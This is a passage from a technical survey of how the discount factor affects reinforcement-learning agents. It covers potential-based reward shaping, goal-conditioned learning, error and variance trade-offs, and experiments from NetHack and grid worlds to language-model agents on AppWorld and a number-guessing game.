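Intermediate rewards can also help if the designer sets them carefully. The paper places a subgoal every three states and gives a reward of −1 for every other step. When every subgoal gives −0.7, only slightly better than an ordinary step, the subjective discount is 0.9510. The definition doesn't allow a value above the task's own discount of 0.95, so the small excess is probably an artefact of the numerical search. Agents with these rewards learned more slowly than agents with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards increase towards the goal, the subjective discount drops to 0.8232 and agents learn much faster.

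With a separate reward for every state, the subjective discount falls to 0.2128. The intermediate rewards are all negative, because otherwise the agent might prefer collecting them to reaching the goal. A different set of rewards, also with one in every state but with an action gap near zero, did much worse, so frequent rewards alone are not enough.

### Shaping rewards and what they leave unchanged

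In 1999, Ng and colleagues published a way to add rewards along the route without any risk of changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these amounts are discounted and added up along a route, the potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

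(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

if the potential is zero once the episode has ended. From a given starting state, every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, this preserves the order of all policies, including those that are not optimal.

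In the long corridor at γ = 0.9, the near goal, five steps to the left, is worth 0.590 and the far goal, fifty steps to the right, is worth 0.052. Suppose a designer tries to draw the agent to the right with a potential that is zero at the left end and rises by 0.1 per cell. The agent starts at a potential of 0.5, so its first step gives a shaping reward of 0.04 if it goes right and −0.14 if it goes left. But over the whole route, shaping subtracts the starting potential of 0.5 from the value of both goals. This leaves them at 0.090 and −0.448, so the near goal is still worth 0.539 more.

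The potential must be zero after the final action, or it acts as an extra reward. At γ = 0.95, the near goal's value is less than 1% higher than the far goal's. If the designer leaves the potential at 5.5 after the agent collects the far reward, the far goal's value rises by 0.40 and the agent goes right. A fixed penalty per step also lacks the necessary correction at the end, which is why it raised the switching discount in the corridor.

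Shaping changes the value of each action in the same way as the return. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the optimal action values after shaping as Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for both actions, the action gap doesn't change. Van Seijen and colleagues' second test used this kind of shaping, with a potential of −100 in every state until the episode ended.

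Shaping can still speed up learning because the information arrives sooner. With Φ equal to the true optimal value of each state, a step towards a single goal earns 0 and a step away earns minus the action gap, so the agent can choose correctly from the next reward alone. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) calls this the best potential for fast learning, but notes that nobody knows the optimal values before learning them. It also cites a proof by Wiewiora that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the action values at Φ instead of zero. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wiewiora established this equivalence for tabular Q-learning, and it doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

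*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers where learning ends up if it converges but not how long that takes, so a bad potential can slow learning without limit. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the potential that rises to the right would send an inexperienced agent away from the goal it should choose.

### Agents that learn to reach any goal

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input and learns a single policy for many goals, and it has the same problem with distant ones. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar et al., 2026) describes how discounting shrinks the value differences between distant states until they are smaller than the network's error.

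Treating several steps as one transition restores the differences in value between good and bad actions. In the row of cells at γ = 0.9, with ten steps per transition, a goal 50 steps away is only five transitions away. The gap in value between ten steps in the right direction and ten in the wrong one is then 0.125, compared with 0.0011 for single steps. Raising γ to 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.99, would give the same discount over ten steps, but the gap for a single step would be only 0.012. But long transitions blur the differences between nearby states, so Dutenhefner and colleagues train one value function for many transition lengths. When training the policy, they give more weight to the lengths that most clearly separate good actions from bad ones. On OGBench, a set of movement and manipulation tasks with recorded data, this raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points over HIQL,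 a method with two levels of control. They also report a relative gain of 73%, which implies a rise from about 34% to 59%.

Training on more distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on recorded data, using states from later in the same recording as goals. A higher discount factor, γ, made these goals more distant. In the tests, a perfect planner gave every policy a series of subgoals at the same fixed distance. Policies trained to imitate the recorded actions still got much worse as γ rose. Those trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the training objective.

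Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the shrinking action gap and partly to the recordings. A robot arranging three cubes can place them in six different orders, so a picture of the finished arrangement doesn't show which cube to pick up first. More distant goals give less information about the next action, and a network trained on such goals learns to rely less on goals in general.

Their analysis covers a common type of learner that favours actions in proportion to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is a fixed constant. For this learner, the absolute size of the gap between action values matters, unlike in the tile-coding experiment. In the row of cells with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, and with both actions equally common in the data, the learner favours the right action by about 180 million to one next to the goal, but by only 1.1 to one 50 steps away. A smaller α would strengthen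 the distant preference but make the nearby one even more extreme.

One remedy is to train a second policy on nearby goals only, and use it to teach the main policy which parts of the situation should affect its actions. With three cubes, adding this step raised the success rate from 4% to 30%, but with four cubes the rate reached only 3%.

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a higher discount factor. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to tell the states that really followed an action from unrelated ones. The method picks a later state at random, on average 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, so a higher γ trains the network on more distant states. The paper tested γ at 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, the last of which corresponds to 1,000 steps, the full length of an episode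 in most of its mazes. Success on the long tasks tested remained low at all three values. The paper's own method, which kept γ at 0.99 and split the route into a varying number of shorter stages, did much better.

Park and colleagues suggest that a higher γ may make it harder for the network to tell near goals from distant ones. The row-of-cells example is consistent with this. At its optimum, the network's score is the logarithm of a discounted probability of reaching the goal, plus a term that doesn't depend on the action. The two actions' scores therefore differ by 2·ln(1/γ) at every distance, as in logarithmic Q-learning. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces this gap from 0.020 to 0.002. The gap can therefore be the same at every distance and still be too small for the method to succeed.

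Whether splitting the route helped depended on how it was split. When Park and colleagues fixed the number of intermediate stages instead of adapting it to the remaining distance, the agent made little progress at building a tower of eight cubes.

These tasks are also hard for reasons other than distance. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) builds the value of a long stretch from the values of its two halves, which limits how far errors accumulate. The method does very well in a giant maze with a humanoid robot, but it does worse than methods that set subgoals on cube tasks, which take fewer steps.

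## What it costs to raise the discount factor

Setting γ very close to 1 addresses most of these problems. In the long corridor, it makes the agent walk to the larger reward from any cell, and in a row of cells it keeps the value of a distant goal from fading. The main drawback for a planner that knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly is more computing time. When an agent learns from experience, the longer effective horizon also lets errors build up in its estimates, usually makes its returns more variable, and slows convergence.

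### Errors, variance and convergence

Suppose every target that an agent trains on is too high by ε, perhaps because its network can't represent the values exactly. With bootstrapping, the estimate for a state picks up this ε and also γ times the error in the estimate for the next state. If e is the error that remains once the estimates settle, then

e = ε + γe, so e = ε/(1−γ)

An error of 0.01 in each target can grow to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and to 10 at γ = 0.999. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove the same limit for an agent that evaluates a policy with an inaccurate model. The error in its action values is at most 1/(1−γ) times its largest single-step error.

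This is the worst case, because errors with opposite signs partly cancel and an error that is the same for every action doesn't affect the choice. But the action gap can be so small that a fraction of the accumulated error can reverse it. For example, the gap is only 0.0122 when the agent is fifty steps from a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99.

Returns also vary more. If each reward carries independent random noise with variance σ², the noise at delay d adds γ^(2d)·σ² to the variance of the return, and the total is

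σ²·(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

The spread of the return grows faster when rewards depend on each other. If a single coin toss at the start decides whether the agent gets 1 or 0 on every step, the return is either 1/(1−γ) or 0, and its standard deviation is proportional to the effective horizon. With a horizon ten times as long, the agent must average 100 times as many episodes to estimate the expected return with the same absolute accuracy, compared with about ten times as many when the noise is independent.

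A higher γ can also make returns vary less. Suppose the only reward is 1 at a goal, which the agent reaches after either 10 or 90 steps. The return is 0.60 or 0.01 at γ = 0.95, but 0.99 or 0.91 at γ = 0.999. The returns vary here only because the discount depends on arrival time.

Raising γ slows convergence because each sweep of the Bellman update is only guaranteed to remove a fraction 1−γ of the largest error. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step forever and starts with an estimate of zero. After k sweeps its estimate is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ), while the true value is 1/(1−γ). With 100 sweeps, the estimate reaches 63% of the true value at γ = 0.99 and 10% at γ = 0.999.

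| γ | Largest growth of a constant error | Standard deviation of the return, independent noise | Sweeps to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 times | 2.3σ | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 7.1σ | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 times | 22.4σ | 4,603 |

### Why a short horizon can plan better from little data

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which belongs to the task, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses for planning. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, then computes the best policy as though the estimates were exact. If the estimates were exact, planning with a lower discount factor than the task's could make the policy worse but not better. With few samples, though, the agent may overfit by picking a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data. This risk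 increases with the number of policies the agent might pick.

The guidance factor, γ, controls how many policies could be optimal. Suppose the states, actions and rewards are fixed, but the transition probabilities can take any values. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and every policy that could already be optimal still can be. For γ close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) such policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the highest reward isn't available in every state. With ten states and two actions, the count goes from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

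Any policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities is also optimal at γ = 0.99 for others. These other probabilities come from slowing the task down, so that on each step the agent has about a 91% chance of staying where it is, while still receiving the reward for its action. At γ = 0.99, the slower movement exactly offsets the weaker discounting. Every policy is worth ten times what it was worth before, so the same one is still the best.

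Jiang and colleagues then bound the loss, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one under the task's own factor γ_e:

loss ≤ R_max·[1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2R_max/(1−γ)²]·√( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest reward, |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the guidance factor γ, and the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. The difference between the two horizons bounds the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and is zero when γ = γ_e. The square-root term bounds the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data and grows with γ. Its factor of 1/(1−γ)² combines two of the effects above, since errors accumulate over the horizon and returns span a wider range.

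The bound explains the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ_e = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. For ten states, two actions, all 1,024 policies, δ = 5% and a guidance factor of 0.99, the bound falls below 100 only with about 270,000 samples of each action in each state.

Their experiment showed the effect with far less data. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. For each task, they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random steps) and planned with eleven guidance factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best guidance factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased.

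But these tasks favour short horizons. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so no state is far away. In the long corridor, an agent planning with a perfect model still chooses the near goal at any γ below 0.950, so more data can't fix this. A designer who doesn't know which kind of task they have can use the data to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues planned on two thirds of the data, scored the policy on the remaining third under the evaluation factor, and kept the γ with the best average score. This came close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data.

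### A low discount factor as a penalty on large values

Amit and colleagues' result that a lower factor acts as regularisation takes one line of algebra. In the simplest bootstrapping method, the agent changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). This can be rewritten in terms of the task's own factor γ_e:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_e)·[ (γ_e/γ)·r + γ_e·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e−γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

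With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is 1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s). This is ordinary learning at 0.99, except that the rewards are slightly larger, the learning step is slightly smaller, and each value is also pulled towards zero. Adding a penalty proportional to V(s)² to the training loss produces the same pull, which restrains the large, unreliable estimates that a network produces when trained on few examples.

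Amit and colleagues tested this on simulated robots using TD3, a method for continuous movements, with at most 200,000 training steps. They judged the final policies by undiscounted reward and repeated each setting 20 times. Discount factors of around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower factors generally did better with fewer. With γ fixed at 0.999, an ordinary penalty on the network's weights helped more than a lower γ in some cases and less in others.

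A learner with γ = 0.99 and the penalty on V(s)² ends up with exactly the same values as a learner with γ = 0.9, so it also goes to the near goal in the long corridor. If a penalty on the weights stabilizes the network just as well, the designer can use that instead, keep a high γ, and avoid most of this change in the agent's preferences.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find that a low discount factor also has an effect they call pessimism, which amounts to optimising for the worst models that the data allow. This is plausible if the discount factor is read as a probability of survival, because planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 is the same as adding a 9% risk at every step that all reward stops. In their experiments, the discount factor had a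 large effect on performance when data were scarce, and also when data were plentiful but the learning method had no other form of caution.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the argument to agents that see only part of their situation. It splits the loss into a bias, which is what a perfect planner loses by using a factor below the Blackwell threshold, and a variance, which is what the agent loses by planning with an estimated model. Above the threshold the bias is zero, so a higher γ can change only the variance.

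One experiment used 10,000 random tasks with ten states each. The states were merged into eight, six, four, two or one observation, so that the agent could no longer tell some of them apart. The Blackwell threshold tended to be lower when there were fewer observations, and with a single observation, γ = 0 was enough.

Part of this result comes from an assumption in the model of a half-blind agent. The model treats every state that could produce an observation as equally likely on every step, whatever the agent did before, so a fully blind agent's actions have no lasting effect. In a real corridor, an agent that can't see its cell still gets closer to the right-hand end by walking right repeatedly.

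Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step up to 500. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly using returns from sampled runs. For each combination of five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, they trained ten agents and tested each on 100 new runs. Without noise, the highest factor, 0.98, did best. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a lower factor could do better, and at 1, no agent learned the task. The next factor below 0.98 was 0.73, which cuts the effective horizon from 50 steps to fewer than 4, so the experiment can't show where between them the best value lies.

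### NetHack: a long rise and a collapse

NetHack is a dungeon game that takes a successful human player between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on it with a reward for uncovering new parts of the map. They tested each discount factor with 8 billion steps of training and five runs. Returns rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values.

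Factors well above the usual 0.99 therefore helped, but only up to a limit. Matthews and colleagues think the collapse probably comes from the higher variance of the estimated returns, but they did not test this separately. The horizon of 2,000 steps doesn't correspond to a fixed number of turns. The agent can wait for 99 turns with a few key presses by entering a number before a command, while moving through a menu takes steps but no turns.

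### OneMax: when episodes outgrow the horizon

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* tests the effect of episode length more directly. The search algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits, and its only feedback is the number of bits it has right. On every step, the agent chooses how many candidate strings to try. The benchmark is a rule that mathematicians derived for this choice. Under that rule, an episode takes about 67 steps for n = 50 and 150 for n = 100.

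With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of 100 steps covers the shorter episodes but not the longer ones. An agent trained with double DQN, a refined version of the neural-network Q-learning used on Atari, matched the rule at n = 50 and was 8% slower at n = 100. Longer strings may be harder for other reasons too, so the better evidence comes from varying γ while n stays the same. For n = 300, the expected running times divided by n were as follows (lower is better, and the rule scores 6.30):

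| γ | Double DQN, plain reward | Double DQN, shifted reward | PPO, plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

With the plain reward, double DQN beat the rule only at the two highest factors. The shifted reward subtracts a constant on every step, which encourages exploration as a step penalty does. With the shifted reward, the agent did best at γ = 0.99, even though the episodes were much longer than the effective horizon of 100 steps, and it still beat the rule at n = 2,000. An agent can therefore sometimes do well with a horizon shorter than the episode, and poor exploration probably caused part of the trouble at γ = 0.99 with the plain reward.

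The shift also makes learning harder at high discount factors. Subtracting a constant c from the reward on every step lowers the values by up to c/(1−γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99 and 5,000c at γ = 0.9998. The network has to learn this large offset before it can represent the small differences between actions. In the study, gradients were very large early in training at every factor from 0.99 up, but they levelled off instead of growing without limit.

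PPO failed at every discount factor in the table. The study attributes this to the variance of returns, which grows exponentially with episode length at γ = 1 but stays around 20 at γ = 0.99. Variance can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did just as badly at γ = 0.99. A week-long automatic search over seven of PPO's settings, including γ, made training steadier but did not produce better policies on the larger problems.

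### MiniGrid: short horizons with a table of values

Learners that use a table, like those that use neural networks, can do worse with a high discount factor. In Samiei and colleagues' grid experiments, the agents used a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation, and the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps as the rewards spread out. Agents with much longer horizons, or with no discount, collected less reward, even though they were scored on the undiscounted sum.

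A likely contributor is that the table doesn't record which rewards the agent has already collected. Samiei and colleagues define the state as only the agent's position and the direction it faces, so the same entry must cover a visit when a nearby cluster is full and a later visit when it is empty. This matters less for a short-sighted agent, which needs to know little beyond what is close by, than for a far-sighted one, which adds up many rewards that may no longer exist. The missing record creates a form of the partial observability that Lefebvre and Durand studied.

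The same applies to Four Rooms, the task with the vanishing jackpot, where the best horizon was 128 steps. Horizons of 32 and 64 steps came close, and longer ones did much worse. An agent doesn't need a long horizon to prefer the jackpot, which is worth 36, to the small rewards, which are worth 0.5 each. With an effective horizon of about 24 steps, it already accepts 100 extra steps to reach a reward 72 times as large. An agent with a horizon of 512 steps accepts far more, so its poor result probably comes from difficulty in learning or from the missing information rather than from a preference for the small rewards.

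### Learning with short horizons, acting with a long one

If a high discount factor mainly makes learning harder, a designer could use low factors for part of the learning and keep the high one for choosing actions. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, do this with four neural networks that train on the same experience, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network after the first adds the previous network's internal signals to its own, layer by layer. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, chooses the actions. Its training errors never change the other three networks, which each learn only from their own targets.

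Bootstrapped targets keep shifting during training because the value estimates in them change. A change in the estimate k steps ahead is scaled by γ^k when it reaches the present target. For k = 32, this factor is 21 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99, so features learned with a low discount factor should have steadier targets.

The figure of 21 greatly overstates the effect in their Atari experiments, because the targets there mix estimates from one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.65 per step before discounting. An estimate 32 steps ahead has a weight of only about one millionth at γ = 0.99, and even less at γ = 0.9. If all the estimates rise by 1 together, Che and colleagues' formula gives a rise in the target of 0.97 at γ = 0.99, 0.76 at γ = 0.9 and 0.51 at γ = 0.75.

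They also measured how much the targets drifted during training by recomputing them for the same recorded moves at 51 points, on 16 games with four runs each. The three short-horizon networks had less drift than networks in the same positions with γ = 0.99 in all 64 comparisons. Some of this difference is expected, because lower discount factors give smaller values, and dividing by the spread of the targets at the start of training doesn't correct for how much the targets grow later.

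Che and colleagues compared the method with a single network of the same design at γ = 0.99 on 57 Atari games, with four runs per game and 2.5 million steps per run. The method improved the final result on 40 games, judged by the median difference between paired runs. The median gain across games was 0.049 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Training took about 12% longer, even though the method has four times as many networks.

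They then changed one part of the method at a time. Averaged over all of training, the full method scored 0.400 and the single network scored 0.316.

| Change to the method | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All four discount factors set to 0.99 | −0.065 |
| No signals passed between networks | −0.080 |
| Later networks' errors also train earlier ones | −0.073 |
| Same short discount for the first three | −0.069 |
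| First three in reverse order | −0.048 |
| First three left untrained | −0.075 |
| One larger network of equal total size | −0.079 |

Setting all the discount factors to 0.99 removes 0.065 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.112) of the method's 0.084 advantage, so most of the gain depends on the lower discount factors, not the extra networks. Che and colleagues explain, using a simplified model, why blocking the later networks' errors matters. When several horizons share features, the longest has by far the largest values, so it dominates the updates and pulls the features back towards the long-horizon target.

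The benefit can take time to appear. On four tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the method was behind on average during the first half of training but finished ahead in 465 of 720 paired runs.

The last network still uses γ = 0.99, so the method keeps the limits of that objective. In the long corridor, its agent would still turn down a tenfold reward that took more than 229 extra steps to reach. Che and colleagues improved learning at 0.99 but did not test whether the same design would let the acting network use 0.999 or higher.

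### Which costs a better learner could avoid

When raising γ hurts performance, the problem may be in the objective or in the learning. A designer can tell which by computing the best policy for each γ exactly on a small version of the task. If the exact policy's score falls as γ rises, the problem is in the objective. This happened in the corridor with an 80-step limit, where a far-sighted agent ran out of time. If the exact policy scores well but the trained agent doesn't, the problem is in the learning.

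In larger tasks, we can only infer indirectly that the problem lies in training. In the OneMax study, double DQN and PPO had the same objective at γ = 1 and the same plain reward, but one scored 6.03 and the other 8.49, so the difference must come from the learning method. In NetHack, raising γ above 0.9995 brings the objective closer to the plain sum of rewards, so a sudden collapse there also suggests a problem with training.

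Accumulated errors, noisy estimates and slow sweeps all depend on the learning or planning method. Exact values have no errors to accumulate, and a planner that directly solves the linear equations for a policy's values doesn't need repeated sweeps. Randomness in the returns remains, but it only does harm when the agent has to estimate their average from samples.

Raising γ can make mistakes caused by scarce data look larger. Suppose two machines both give a reward of 1 on every step until they break down, one with a 1% risk per step and the other with 1.1%. Choosing the worse machine loses 0.8% of the value at γ = 0.9 and 8% at γ = 0.999. An agent needs to watch each machine for about 83,000 steps before the difference in risk reaches twice its standard error. No algorithm can avoid this need for data without other information. A lower γ makes the mistake look smaller, but doesn't make the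 better machine any easier to identify.

A very high γ also gives the agent little incentive to reach its goal quickly, however well it learns. At γ = 0.9999, wasting 100 steps on the way to a goal loses only 1% of the goal's value. A designer who cares about speed then has to change the rewards, for example by adding a penalty for each step, and that penalty again shifts the choice towards nearer goals.

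## Alternatives to one fixed discount per step

Setting γ to 1 removes the preference for the near goal. In the long corridor, with a reward of 1 five steps to the left and a reward of 10 fifty steps to the right, the two goals are then worth 1 and 10 from every cell. The return stays finite as long as every episode has to end, but it no longer depends on how long the agent takes to reach a goal.

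### Language models and undiscounted episodes

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning set γ to 1, and that few researchers have tried other values. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. With γ = 1, every step of a successful response has the same return, however long the response is. A lower γ would make success worth less after a long response, so it would favour short ones. Designers who want short responses usually add a separate rule instead. ThinkPrune, one method the survey describes, gives no reward to responses above a length limit and lowers that limit during training.

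The effect of a discount depends on what counts as a step. In *GEM*, an open-source collection of training tasks for language-model agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) distinguish three options: a single token (a word or part of a word), a whole response, or the entire interaction. If a response has 500 tokens, a discount factor of 0.95 per response corresponds to about 0.9999 per token. Applying 0.95 to every token instead would reduce a reward one response away to less than a hundred-billionth of its value.

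If the entire interaction is treated as one step, there is no delay to discount. Many researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) this way. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces each one according to how its total reward compares with the group's average. Liu and colleagues point out that treating the interaction as one step fixes γ at 1.

Consider an agent that can reach its goal by a 10-turn route that succeeds 60% of the time or a 20-turn route that succeeds 80% of the time. A turn is one response, and success brings a reward of 1. The short route is worth more when

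0.6γ^10 > 0.8γ^20

or γ^10 < 0.75, which means γ below about 0.972.

| γ | Value of 10-turn route | Value of 20-turn route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.209 | 0.097 |
| 0.95 | 0.359 | 0.287 |
| 0.99 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

At γ = 0.95, the agent accepts a success rate 20 percentage points lower to save ten turns. At γ = 0.99, it takes the more reliable route but still loses 1% of the value for each extra turn. So a designer who wants reliability first and speed second can raise γ instead of removing the discount.

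The long route is better only if the agent gets one attempt. If the agent can notice a failure and start again, two tries at the short route give it an 84% chance of success within the same 20 turns, and the short route is better at every γ. But an agent that has already sent a message or deleted a file often can't start again.

### A guessing game where a discount helps

Liu and colleagues tested the discount factor on a game in which the agent guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each wrong guess whether the number is higher or lower. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a version of REINFORCE, a method that makes each response more or less likely depending on the discounted return that followed it. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns, and the agent moved towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

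They put the optimal number of turns at log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This is slightly too high for an average, because binary search sometimes guesses the number early. It takes at most six guesses and averages 4.86.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left 22 as the only possible number. The agent trained at γ = 0.999 used up its guesses without finding the number, and repeated at least one of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an incentive to finish early. The incentive is weak at γ = 0.999, where a correct sixth guess is worth only 0.4% more than a correct tenth one, compared with 52% more at γ = 0.9.

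But even with no discount, and so no incentive to finish early, an agent with ten guesses should still use a method that always finds the number in time. The agent at γ = 0.999 therefore did worse than its own objective allowed, which points to a problem with learning. The set-up may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues report that the agent used all ten trials, but the prompt they print gives a limit of 50 turns.

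The fastest strategy in the game is also the most reliable, so a low discount factor does little harm. In their other experiments, Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for games and search-based questions, and γ = 1 for the rest. Researchers who use GRPO on whole interactions can't adjust a per-step discount in this way, and some adjust the maximum number of turns instead.

### Longer tasks where a discount hurts

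Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on longer tasks in *ProCredit*. They trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with automatic checks of the final result. A typical request might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. The agents trained on 90 tasks, with a limit of 50 turns per attempt, and were tested on 168 others.

Their method runs the checks after every turn. The turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and completing the task adds 1 at the end. The method then combines two kinds of credit:

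- The first compares an attempt's total reward with the totals of other attempts at the same task, without any discount.
- The second is the discounted return from each turn onwards, minus the average for all turns on that task.

The experiment varied γ only in the second kind. The results below show the percentage of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
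|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points across the three models. The smallest model's gain is only about as large as the variation between runs. The other two gains are more convincing, but their exact size is uncertain because results varied widely at γ = 0.95. With the same change, a second method, GiGPO, which groups turns by the checks already passed, gained 5.5 points with the middle model and 17.4 with the largest, but almost nothing with the smallest.

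Ma and colleagues trace the loss to what they call a length tax. An extra turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, so at γ = 0.95 those rewards add 5% less to the credit of each earlier turn. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the attempts have equal total rewards and differ only in their discounted credit. In 92% to 94% of these groups of attempts, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16% of groups.

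The trained agents used fewer turns but failed more often on tasks of medium and high difficulty. The table shows average turns and success rates for the two smaller models. The last column gives the discount factor below which the shorter, less successful behaviour would be worth more, calculated with the formula from the two-route example.

| Model and tasks | Trained at γ = 1 | Trained at γ = 0.95 | Shorter is better below |
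|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 turns, 73.8% | 20.2 turns, 69.0% | 0.982 |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 turns, 20.2% | 29.3 turns, 17.9% | 0.973 |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 turns, 78.7% | 18.0 turns, 64.8% | 0.946 |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 turns, 19.4% | 24.1 turns, 9.8% | 0.908 |

For the smaller model, both values are above 0.95, so an agent that discounts by 0.95 per turn should accept more failures to finish sooner. This preference doesn't fully explain the larger model's losses on the hard tasks, because even by the discounted measure it would have done better to take seven more turns and succeed twice as often. The discount probably also made learning worse. This estimate is rough because it uses average turn counts and leaves out the rewards for partial progress.

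A further test supports a second cause. When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the two larger models completed about 74% of tasks. This was roughly halfway between the middle model's original results with and without discounting, and closer to the undiscounted result for the largest model. Some of the damage therefore came from discounting groups that included failures.

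The experiments did not include values of γ between 0.95 and 1. A reward 31 turns away keeps 20% of its value at γ = 0.95 but 73% at γ = 0.99, so a mild discount might have avoided most of the loss.

The choice of discount matters less when episodes are very short. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code in at most three turns. Its average score on two tests was 46.9% at γ = 0.9 and 46.2% at γ = 1. They conclude that 0.9 is best, but give no measure of the spread between runs.

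However, the comparison may mix two changes, because the scores for γ = 1 on both tests are identical to those of a version with neither the discount nor partial credit for wrong answers. When neither version gave partial credit, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

### Average reward

Tasks that never end need another way to compare policies without a discount. One option is the average reward per step, also called the gain:

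g = the limit, as n grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(n−1)] / n

If the agent in the long corridor returns to its starting cell whenever it collects a reward, it can repeat the trip forever. A trip to the near goal takes six steps, counting the one that collects the reward, and a trip to the far goal takes 51. The average reward per step is 1/6, or 0.167, for the near goal and 10/51, or 0.196, for the far goal, so an agent that maximises average reward goes right, to the far goal. A discounting agent would need a γ above about 0.993 to do the same, compared with 0.950 for a single trip. Repetition raises the threshold because an agent that goes left, to the near goal, can soon collect again.

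Average reward can favour the smaller goal. If the far reward were 8 instead of 10, its gain would fall to 0.157 and the agent would go left. Going left is the right choice if the agent can repeat the trip, because it collects more in total.

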